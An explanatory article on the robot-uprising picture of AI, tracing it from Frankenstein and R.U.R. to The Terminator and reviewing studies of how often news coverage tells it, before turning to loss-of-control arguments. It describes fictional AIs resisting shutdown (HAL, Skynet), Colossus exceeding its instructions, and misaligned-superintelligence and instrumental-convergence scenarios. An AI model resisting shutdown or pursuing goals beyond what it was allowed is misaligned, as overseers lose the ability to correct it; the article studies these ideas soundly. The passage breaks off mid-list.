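# AI as a robot uprising: the popular picture, the press coverage and the critics

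## Where does the picture of a robot uprising come from?

A robot uprising is a story in which intelligent machines turn on their makers and fight humanity for control of the world. Writers have told versions of it since the nineteenth century. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek gave it most of its present shape in 1920, and Hollywood made it widely known with *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Journalists now borrow its images for news about artificial intelligence (AI), the building of computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Some researchers and campaigners also argue that advanced AI could escape human control, and some of them think this could kill everyone. Critics often reply that these people have seen too many films. Judging that reply requires knowing what the films show and how much of it is older than they are.

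### The parts of the frame

In communication research, a frame is a way of presenting a subject that selects some of its features and leaves out others. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. American foreign news that used the Cold War frame did all four. It presented civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

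What a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When people were told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, compared with 22 per cent when they were told that it would leave 400 dead. Entman cautions, however, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced its readers.

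The robot-uprising frame presents AI as a hostile rival, often with a robot body, that turns against humanity. It has six parts: the machine has a body, it has a will of its own, it is hostile to people, all machines are on one side, all of humanity is on the other, and the two sides fight an open war. In Entman's terms, the problem is an enemy, the cause is that the enemy became self-aware, the blame falls on the machine (and sometimes on its inventor), and the remedy is to fight it or switch it off. The older works supplied these parts a few at a time.

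### A guilty maker and a fitter rival

The maker's guilt in the robot uprising story comes from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life and flees in fear. The creature teaches itself to speak and write, is rejected everywhere, and finally asks Victor for a companion. Victor agrees and starts making one, but he begins to fear that the pair might have offspring who would endanger humanity. He destroys the unfinished female in front of the creature, which kills his best friend and his bride in revenge.

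The stage and film versions of Frankenstein differ greatly from Shelley's novel, as an Aberystwyth University essay on the fear of technology points out. Hollywood added the criminal brain and the random rampage, which encouraged audiences to see the creature as evil from the start. In the novel, the creature becomes dangerous because Victor makes it without thinking about the consequences and then abandons it. There is only one creature and its grievance is private, so nothing in the book amounts to an uprising. But Victor already worries that the creature's offspring could threaten humanity's survival.

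The idea of machines as a rival species came from Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, who was then living in New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter he wrote to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius, applies the theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to engines and clocks. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life and argues that people are building their own successor as ruler of the earth by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day.

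Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, summarises the letter as a prediction that machines would enslave man, and adds that Butler reused it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) and that Darwin took offence. This summary is incomplete. Butler does write of servitude, but he expects the machines to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because machines will still need people to build and repair them. Butler himself calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is already impossible, the servitude has already begun. The tone is at least half satirical, but his sequence of a fitter rival, slowly growing dependence and a point after which nobody can switch the machines off has lasted.

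### *R.U.R.* and the revolt of the workers

Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in January 1921, introduced the word "robot", which comes from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* explains. Čapek's robots are made in a factory by the hundred thousand. Earlier artificial people were usually automata, clockwork figures built for show, which the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot* describes as rare and usually solitary.

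*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923, English text) opens as a comedy about labour costs. A robot sells for 150 dollars, costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run and does the work of two and a half men. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects poverty and toil to disappear within ten years. Instead, American workers revolt and smash the robots, people give the robots firearms to use against the workers, and governments turn them into soldiers. Human births stop. Universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse and the armies want more robots. Domin's wife Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, and the company's physiologist, Dr Gall, answers that no one has the courage. Then an organisation of robots issues a manifesto ordering robots everywhere to kill all mankind. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because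 he works with his hands.

In Čapek's play, the robots' will and hostility come from being made more like people. An ordinary robot wants nothing and does not mind being scrapped. At Helena's request, Gall has secretly altered a few hundred of them to be more human, and one of these, Radius, announces that he wants to be "master over people". In the epilogue, Radius justifies the massacre by telling the last man alive to read history.

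Domin's final plan in the play is to divide the robots. He wants to open a factory in every country and make "National Robots" of different colours and languages, who would hate each other and so leave humanity safe. The humans are already divided, and their governments have been buying robots for wars against one another.

Under siege, the managers quarrel over who is to blame. Gall blames his own alterations to the robots. Busman, who runs the business side, calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, so he dismisses Gall's confession and blames the number of robots, which he says demand dictated. Alquist, the builder, blames profit and progress. Hallemeier, the head of robot training, insists that "Nobody is to blame except the Robots." These are four rival causal interpretations in Entman's sense, and later films mostly kept Hallemeier's.

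Early audiences interpreted Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in more than one way. The Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) described the plot as "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". At a London debate on the play the following summer, reported by The Spectator (1923), the writer G. K. Chesterton assumed it was about industry and capitalism. Čapek himself spoke of control and did not mention war when he told a London weekly that the brain's product "has escaped the control of human hands", as quoted in Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*.

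Čapek also objected, in a 1935 newspaper column, to his robots having turned into mechanical men. His were made of artificial flesh mixed in vats, as Ars Technica's *A "robot" should be chemical, not steel* (2024) recounts. The English translation of the play dropped a character, Damon, whom Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, considers central to the play's philosophical themes.

### Asimov's objection

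In an introduction to his own robot stories, quoted on a University of Michigan site, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov recalled tiring as a boy in the 1930s of the "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which people make robots and the robots destroy them. He called the attitude behind it the Frankenstein complex, and defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". It differs from the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost but not quite human. According to Robohub's *The Original I, Robot Had a Frankenstein Complex*, people with the complex believe that intelligent robots will rise against their creators whatever the robots look like.

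From 1939 Asimov wrote stories intended to combat the Frankenstein complex. In an argument that Aberystwyth University quotes at length, he reasoned as an engineer that knives have hilts and stairs have banisters because people think about the dangers of what they make, and that robots are also made by people. His Three Laws of Robotics, which he first spelled out in 1942, were the equivalent of the hilt. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

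Asimov's answer to the fear is weaker than it looks, and his own fiction is good evidence against it, since so many of his plots depend on the laws conflicting or failing. Gizmodo's *How Isaac Asimov's Non-Deadly Robots Got Lethal* ranks ten of his robots by how close they came to overthrowing the laws. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the laws "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them. The comparison with knives also assumes that the makers know how to fit the hilt, which people who worry about losing control of AI dispute.

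### From HAL to Skynet

Cold War film-makers put computers in charge of more dangerous equipment. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter and kills four of the five crew after learning that they may disconnect it. HAL speaks politely throughout and has no quarrel with anyone outside the ship. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government hands its nuclear missiles to a computer, which discovers a Soviet counterpart and joins forces with it. Together they take over the world to prevent war, the task their builders had set, and fire missiles at people who disobey. Colossus acts without malice but carries out its instructions further than anyone wanted.

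James Cameron's *The Terminator* has all six parts of the frame. The American military entrusts its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Its machines hunt the survivors until a man named John Connor organises a resistance and, in 2029, defeats them. As a last resort, Skynet sends a Terminator, a metal robot covered in living flesh, back to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill Connor's mother Sarah before she can conceive him. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese fathers John and dies in the fight, and Sarah crushes the robot in a hydraulic press. In the 1991 sequel, we learn that Skynet attacked when its operators panicked and tried to shut it down. The film's best-known image, a metal skeleton with red eyes, shows a foot soldier, while Skynet itself has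 no body and hardly appears.

*The Matrix* starts after the machines have won. They keep people in pods as a source of energy and occupy their minds with a simulated world, while the few who are free fight on underground.

| Work | Body | Own will | Hostility | Machines united | Humanity united | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | Yes | Yes | After rejection | No, one creature | No | No |
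| Butler's letter (1863) | Yes | Slight | No | As a species | No | Only as the author's proposal |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Yes, of flesh | In a few hundred | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *2001* (1968) | A spaceship | Yes | To the crew | No | No | No |
| *Colossus* (1970) | No | Yes | No | Yes, two merge | Partly | Threats and missile strikes |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
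| *The Matrix* (1999) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes |

The idea of humans united against the machines came later than the rest of the picture. Adams, Rottinghaus and Wallace (2016) group *Frankenstein*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as a single warning that technology will one day destroy us. This seems to oversimplify the first two. Victor Frankenstein's conduct causes most of the harm in Shelley's novel, and the artificial people in *Blade Runner* are a few fugitives who want to live longer.

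### The machine as competitor

Another old fear is that intelligent machines, without being hostile, will do the work better than people and make them superfluous. The first act of *R.U.R.* is mostly about this. British newspapers took up the theme as soon as they had real computers to write about. In 1946 they reported that the mathematician Alan Turing expected it would one day be as easy to put a question to a machine as to a man. According to other newspaper predictions from that period, collected by Oxford University Press (2018), thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant and reduce the rest to "moronic button-pushers" in the service of an aristocracy of super-minds. Humans might even die out, without any machine revolt, as "victims of their own brain products". When a pilot model of Turing's computer, the ACE, went on public display, the press found it nearly as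 frightening as the atom bomb.

Games let reporters cover humans and machines as opponents in a match. The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in 1770, puzzled audiences for decades. An article revealed in 1857 that a person was hidden inside, according to Brewminate's *Ancient Dreams of Intelligent Machines*. In May 1997 a real machine, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. *Newsweek* had announced the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand".

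That headline borrows the two camps and the battle from the uprising story, with Kasparov representing humanity. But Deep Blue had no desires, and a team of IBM engineers, advised by grandmasters, was working on its side. Journalists can therefore use half of the uprising frame without claiming that any machine has a will or means harm, which makes it harder to count uprising stories in the press.

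### Hopes, fears and the question of Japan

The competitor and the rebel both have a place in the scheme of Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, who surveyed 300 works, fictional and non-fictional. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
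| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil every desire | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

Control links the two columns. In the description of a lecture, Dihal explains that machines would need humanlike qualities to do what we hope, and that the same qualities would let them choose not to do it. Uprising pairs with dominance because people who want power over others build armies. In both *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator*, the machines that attack humanity are ones that governments had armed against other people.

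In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put the eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. Obsolescence was the best known, at 55 per cent, and uprising came third, at 44 per cent. But the survey described uprising as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". That sentence doesn't mention robots, malice or war, so the figure cannot show how many people had the film picture in mind. The answers people gave in their own words are better evidence of that. Of the 622 who described AI as they would to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

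Cave and Dihal drew their scheme from Western stories in English, and commentators often contrast that tradition with Japan's. The usual counterexample is Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952 and is about a robot child who protects people. Another is Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a hapless schoolboy. The contrast has some basis, but it is easy to exaggerate. *R.U.R.* played in Tokyo in 1924, and Tezuka's earlier comic *Metropolis* (1949) has an artificial being who leads robots in an attack on humans.

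The stories people tell about robots may not reflect how they feel about them. According to Robohub, whether people really have a Frankenstein complex is endlessly debated. The uprising story seems to be Western in origin, as are most of its famous examples. But a list of comics and films cannot establish the much stronger claim that Westerners fear robots while the Japanese love them.

### Three separate claims

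An "AI takeover" can mean the picture from films, an argument about control or a prediction of extinction. The picture from films is the six-part story of hostile robots at war with humanity.

The loss-of-control argument is that people may build AI systems so capable that nobody can correct or stop them, and that such systems may not do what people want. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. A misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous without a body or any hatred of people, and in this respect researchers' scenarios resemble Colossus more than Skynet.

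The extinction claim is the further claim that if people did lose control, everyone could die. It is narrower than the claim that AI poses an existential risk, because that term covers both human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The permanent domestication of humans that Butler described would be an existential catastrophe even if the machines fed people well, treated them kindly and killed nobody.

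Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. If an AI system evades its operators' instructions in a laboratory test, that bears on the loss-of-control argument, but it has little bearing on whether anyone would die and none on whether robots will come to hate us. Pointing out that a cyborg from 2029 is absurd discredits a film plot but doesn't weaken the argument about control. A person can also accept that argument and still reject the extinction claim, because they think people would regain control in time or would go on living with less of it.

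## How much news coverage of AI actually tells this story?

Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists and technologists in private companies complain in conversation that the press is obsessed with killer robots, and several describe the coverage as relentlessly negative. Zachary Lipton, then a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "sensationalised crap" in the Guardian. Such articles exist, some of them with a still of the T-600, a robot from the *Terminator* films. But people in the industry are likely to remember the articles that annoyed them, and a few bad examples don't show how common such articles are.

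The complaint is that news coverage of AI is mostly negative, and that the negative coverage is mostly about machines turning on people. Researchers have tested the claim about tone many times, but they have rarely tested the claim about content directly, so most of the evidence on content comes from counts they made for other purposes.

### What the counts measure

Content analysis is the systematic coding and counting of what appears in a sample of articles. The simplest kind gives each article a sentiment score, which measures how positive or negative its wording is. Older programs do this by looking words up in a list, while newer ones use a language model. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used a language model to score 22,230 articles from sites such as Wired and The Verge. The researchers split each article into chunks,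 used a model trained on about 58 million tweets to estimate how likely each chunk was to be negative, neutral or positive, and averaged the results. The coverage was generally positive, though both the positive and the negative shares have risen since 2022. Sentiment scores don't record what an article is about, so an article about a chatbot that gives bad legal advice could get the same score as one about a robot army, and a cheerful review of a new *Terminator* film would count as positive.

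Counts of frames come closer to answering the question, but researchers use the word "frame" in several senses. Finding frames in Entman's sense usually takes a human reader. Linguists use "semantic frame" for something much smaller, a standard situation with roles to fill. The verb "warn", for example, calls up a situation with a speaker and a topic. A computer can find thousands of these, but a warning may be about cheating in exams rather than a robot uprising. Other researchers let a program group words that tend to occur together and treat the groups as frames. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, point out that such frames are largely topics, such as "AI & Healthcare".

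Researchers can also sort the harms in articles into risk categories to see which dangers journalists write about, but someone needs to check that the danger comes from AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) gives examples that would mislead a keyword search. In one article, the "threat" was government action against universities, and AI came up only because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had mentioned its "beneficial use". To guard against this, the researchers read the 20 most typical articles in each of 18 topics and kept a topic if at least five of them described harm from AI. They kept the data and cybersecurity topic, where 11 of the 20 articles did.

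*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) comes closest to measuring one part of the uprising frame, the idea that the machine has a will of its own. It develops an index of "AI anxiety" for headlines in European and American newspapers, defined as the anxiety a headline conveys by presenting AI as a sort of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. A headline can present AI this way without any hostility or war. None of these methods counts the six parts of the robot-uprising frame together, so its share of the news can only be estimated from broader categories.

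### A business story

Until ChatGPT appeared in 2022, journalists treated AI mainly as business news. J. Scott Brennen led a study of British coverage in 2018 at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, which Nielsen directed. Nielsen recounts that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. People from industry made up 33 per cent of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities. Brennen's team thought the coverage exaggerated AI's promise, leading readers to expect a collection of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". Researchers in Canada also found that technology news was optimistic and included very few critical voices.

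These figures show who set the agenda but do not measure tone. An article that starts from a company's announcement can still be alarming.

Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the complaint about tone. They called press critics' belief that negative coverage, especially the use of pictures from *The Terminator*, is to blame for public worries about AI "Terminator Syndrome". They feared that this belief would keep AI scientists from engaging with journalists and the public at all. They ran Google's sentiment analysis tool on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative.

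That result is useful but limited. Ryazanov and colleagues object that studies of this type often rely on black-box methods, whose scores are hard to interpret. The average could also be favourable even if *Terminator* stories appeared regularly, because a few hundred frightening articles would barely affect an average that included thousands about new products.

German evidence from the same period is more informative about content. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) used a computer to sort 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics. Economic topics took up the most space. Science fiction could have appeared in two others, one on AI in novels, films and exhibitions and one on the future of AI, chiefly its utopias and dystopias. No topic accounted for more than 5.5 per cent of the material. Counting both topics in full would overstate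 coverage of a robot uprising, because a review of a robot film does not present the uprising as news and an article about an AI utopia describes the opposite outcome.

However, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of coverage in The New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026).

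Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors later reviewed 30 studies of AI news. Most had found a strong increase in coverage and, in words that Nielsen quotes, "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". This is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that the press was relentlessly negative, but it is biased. The New York Times was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies that Ryazanov and colleagues examined, and people who read free news sites may have seen different coverage.

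### More warnings after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To see how news coverage changed, Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. The researchers extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and used a program to label every semantic frame in them, which produced about 420,000 labels.

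They then listed frames about danger, including deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles containing at least one of these rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent afterwards. The warning frame grew the most, to as much as three times its earlier share.

A sentence with a danger frame may present AI as protection against the danger, such as software that catches fraudsters. Two people therefore read 400 of these sentences, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the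 other's.

If there are uprising stories in this material, many of them are probably among the unspecified threats. But a sentence about "the dangers of AI" may refer to a Skynet-style uprising, to unemployment, or to nothing in particular. Another result points away from the film picture. The share of sentences in which AI thinks, knows or speaks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent, although their number grew from 190 to 1,011 as coverage increased. The study also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the rise in warnings, because the later period included the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a halt to training the largest AI models.

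Nielsen quotes early research that found British headlines about generative AI, which produces text and images, "oscillating" between solutions to society's problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". Coverage was more measured in three serious newspapers that João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined for the period from June 2020 to September 2023: The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found a recurring assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

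Those comparisons express a fear of catastrophe, and Magalhães and Smit treat them as a sign of existential fears. But they differ from the uprising story because a nuclear weapon has no will and takes no side. These newspapers also described a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens, whereas the uprising story puts all of humanity on the same side.

In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) analysed British news articles that present AI as an existential risk and observed that they often refer to familiar fiction about it. Because she selected articles on that subject, her analysis can show how such articles work but not how common they are in AI coverage.

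### Which harms the press reports

The most detailed evidence on content comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They gathered English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and managed to download 31,252. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarise each negative effect. This produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles.

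GPT-4o then assigned each effect to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. The researchers had sorted 300 of the effects by hand as a check. The model scored 0.90 against their answers, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

The table gives the five largest categories for the American articles.

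| Category | What it includes | Share of American articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Inequality, economic and cultural effects, environmental damage | 37.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, cyberattacks, targeted manipulation | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, misrepresentation, toxic content | 20.2% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities, loss of control | 20.0% |
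| Misinformation | False information that AI produces | 19.5% |

An article can count in several rows, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. They are percentages of the articles that report some harm, which made up about 40 per cent of all those the researchers downloaded from the six countries. If American outlets reported harm about as often as the whole sample did, the safety category appeared in roughly 8 per cent of all American articles on AI.

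Takeover stories would normally fall under the safety category, but that category also covers ordinary malfunctions, such as an unreliable system or a chatbot whose safeguards users can easily break. The 20.0 per cent figure is therefore not the share of takeover stories.

Coverage in this category depended partly on an outlet's politics. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about weak performance and complained, for example, that ChatGPT lacked "a real moral compass". Right-leaning ones concentrated on capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction, describing AI that could "annihilate" humankind or bring a "loss of control over human civilization". Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with quotations but do not count the extinction stories. The right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8 per cent of the 7,893 American articles, or about 460.

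Right-leaning outlets worried more about misuse of AI than about extinction. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of their articles, often in the form of fears that the government would "make AI woke" or use it to "push a leftist agenda". Left-leaning outlets also feared that people would misuse AI, in their case far-right conspiracy theorists spreading false claims about voter fraud.

### A separate count of existential risk

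*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, used a larger sample of 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same period, of which 16,312 reported harm. This study had a separate category for existential risks, which included human extinction, loss of control over AI systems and AI that works against human interests. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of the articles that reported harm, while societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent.

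The 7.24 per cent is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of all AI articles in the sample. Allaham and colleagues call existential risks "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting.

The classification was much less reliable in this study, with an average score of 0.60. The researchers kept only categories in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had identified themselves, but in some of these it also flagged many cases wrongly. The true share could therefore be noticeably higher or lower, though it would have to be many times higher for "obsessed" to be a fair description.

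The share was 9.0 per cent in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 per cent in North America. Worldwide, it was 9.1 per cent in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones. The highest figure, 23.1 per cent, was for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained very few of them. The North American figure suggests that most of the American safety category consists of more ordinary failures, although the two studies classified harms differently and their numbers do not match exactly.

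Even this category covers more than robot uprisings. It combines the loss-of-control argument with the extinction claim, and it includes articles about AI leading to war or the use of nuclear weapons. It would include a sober interview with a scientist about misalignment, but not a joke about Skynet in a review of a robot vacuum cleaner. The full robot uprising seen in films is probably rarer in news text than 2.8 per cent, except as a joke or a passing comparison.

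### Counts from 2026

Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets for January 2025 to June 2026 and found that AI coverage stayed at around 10 per cent of all stories, compared with about 2 per cent for climate change. If existential risk still had the same share of AI coverage as in 2022–2024, it would appear in about three of every thousand news stories. That is a rough guess, but it shows how, with so much AI news, a regular reader could see the subject often even if it made up only a small share of coverage.

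The newer studies of tone mostly describe a cautious or mildly favourable press. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and rated 47 per cent of them positive and 32 per cent neutral. Articles about companies are unlikely to mention robot uprisings, so the Danish figures are evidence only about tone.

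Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, measured the tone of articles separately from how they talk about the future. In 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, the tone became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, while language about the future became more positive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the press is preoccupied with an AI apocalypse. Paluch found no reliable overall change in the month after ChatGPT's release, which seems to contradict Ryazanov and colleagues, but the two studies looked at different things. Paluch compared single months before and after the launch and searched only for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which misses articles that mention only "ChatGPT".

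The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news articles, which gives an idea of the subjects that now fill the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Because the monitor collects events, it will tend to miss articles that only speculate about a takeover.

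The media-monitoring company CARMA analysed 6,006 articles that 500 outlets published between January and June 2026. Its report, *Perceptions of AI* (2026), describes a shift in AI's image from "productivity tool to strategic infrastructure" and identifies military uses, a backlash among Generation Z and the role of chief executives as hot topics. Literal killer robots are most likely to appear under military uses, as weapons that one group of people uses against another.

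Anthis and colleagues combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identified three main debates: how people should make AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down AI development. The second and third overlap with parts of the uprising story, since a machine with a mind could have a will of its own, and people who fear losing control may want to slow down. However, the debate over speed is among people rather than between people and machines.

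### Robots in the pictures

Counting words misses the pictures, where film robots are easiest to find. A careful article about a language model can still have a metal skeleton at the top, and readers tend to notice and remember pictures more than text. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, cites the Terminator, Ava from the film *Ex Machina* and the Cylons from the television series *Battlestar Galactica* as examples of how German media have illustrated AI. Software has no appearance, so it is hard for picture editors to illustrate. Stock images, which agencies sell for general use, are a quick solution, and many show humanoid robots.

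Critics say that illustrating an article about AI with a robot is like illustrating an article about apples with a photograph of a pear. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, campaigns against such pictures and offers free alternatives. It points out that a web search for "AI images" mostly brings up humanoid robots and other science fiction motifs. Besides objecting to frightening robots, the project argues that pictures likening machine intelligence to human intelligence encourage unrealistic expectations and hide the people who build AI and are responsible for it.

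Few researchers have counted the pictures in news coverage of AI, and their results differ. Zhai and colleagues (2024) used a computer to analyse images from articles on the website AI Topics. Robots were the most common type, and their share grew between 2015 and 2019. Kong (2019) found people in 72 per cent of The New York Times's AI images and 85 per cent of China Daily's. When the two newspapers' pictures showed AI itself, it was usually as a humanoid robot.

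The most careful count covers 818 images from six national newspapers and magazines in Germany, published in 2019 and in the year from November 2022. Three coders recorded the objects in each image. People made up 44 per cent of the objects in the earlier period and 45 per cent in the later one, and most of them were the protagonists of the articles. The share of robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent, while the share of computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent. The coders also compared the pictures with the texts and found no pronounced mismatch. This comparison matters because a photograph of a robot is a suitable illustration for an article about robots.

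The number of robots in the German sample roughly doubled, from about 35 to about 70, even though their share fell. The coders recorded 219 objects in 2019 and 1,009 in the later year. The count leaves out tabloids and websites, where stock images may well be more common. The evidence so far supports the complaint about robots better for pictures than for text, but the complaint is too strong for the German quality press.

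Many robots in stock images also look friendlier than the T-600. A white plastic humanoid with its chin in its hand gives AI a body and suggests that it has a mind, but doesn't suggest a war with humans.

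## What does the picture get wrong about how AI could do harm?

People who take loss of control seriously and their critics disagree about most other questions about AI risk, but both object to the picture of a robot uprising. The first group says it gives the machine the wrong reasons for doing harm, which makes a real danger look silly. The critics say it leaves out the people who build AI systems, pay for them and decide where to use them. Both objections could be right, although they direct attention to different sources of harm.

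### Harm without hatred

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI, won't give an interview until the journalist promises not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson, who interviewed him for the Times of London in 2019, found this a little ironic because Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and politicians. The rule hasn't worked very well. Fortson's own newspaper had just illustrated a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* with a Terminator, and the magazine IEEE Spectrum illustrated Russell's own article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, with a robot hand holding a human skull.

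The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released *Slaughterbots* with Russell and shares his impatience with the Terminator. Its *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* lists three misconceptions in the film scenario: worry about consciousness, about evil and about robots. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car has feelings. Malice doesn't matter either, because the danger comes from competence. The institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* compares humanity to an anthill on land that engineers, who have nothing against ants, are about to flood for a hydroelectric project.

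In one of Russell's examples, people ask a very capable system to cure cancer. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because testing millions of new compounds on the whole population at once is the fastest way to find a cure. In another example, a system restores the oceans to their proper acidity through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Russell likens these systems' owners to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

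These examples explain how a machine could do enormous harm while following instructions, but not why people couldn't stop it halfway. To explain that, researchers rely on instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

1. The system predicts what each available action would lead to, scores the results by how well they serve its goal, and picks the action with the highest expected score.
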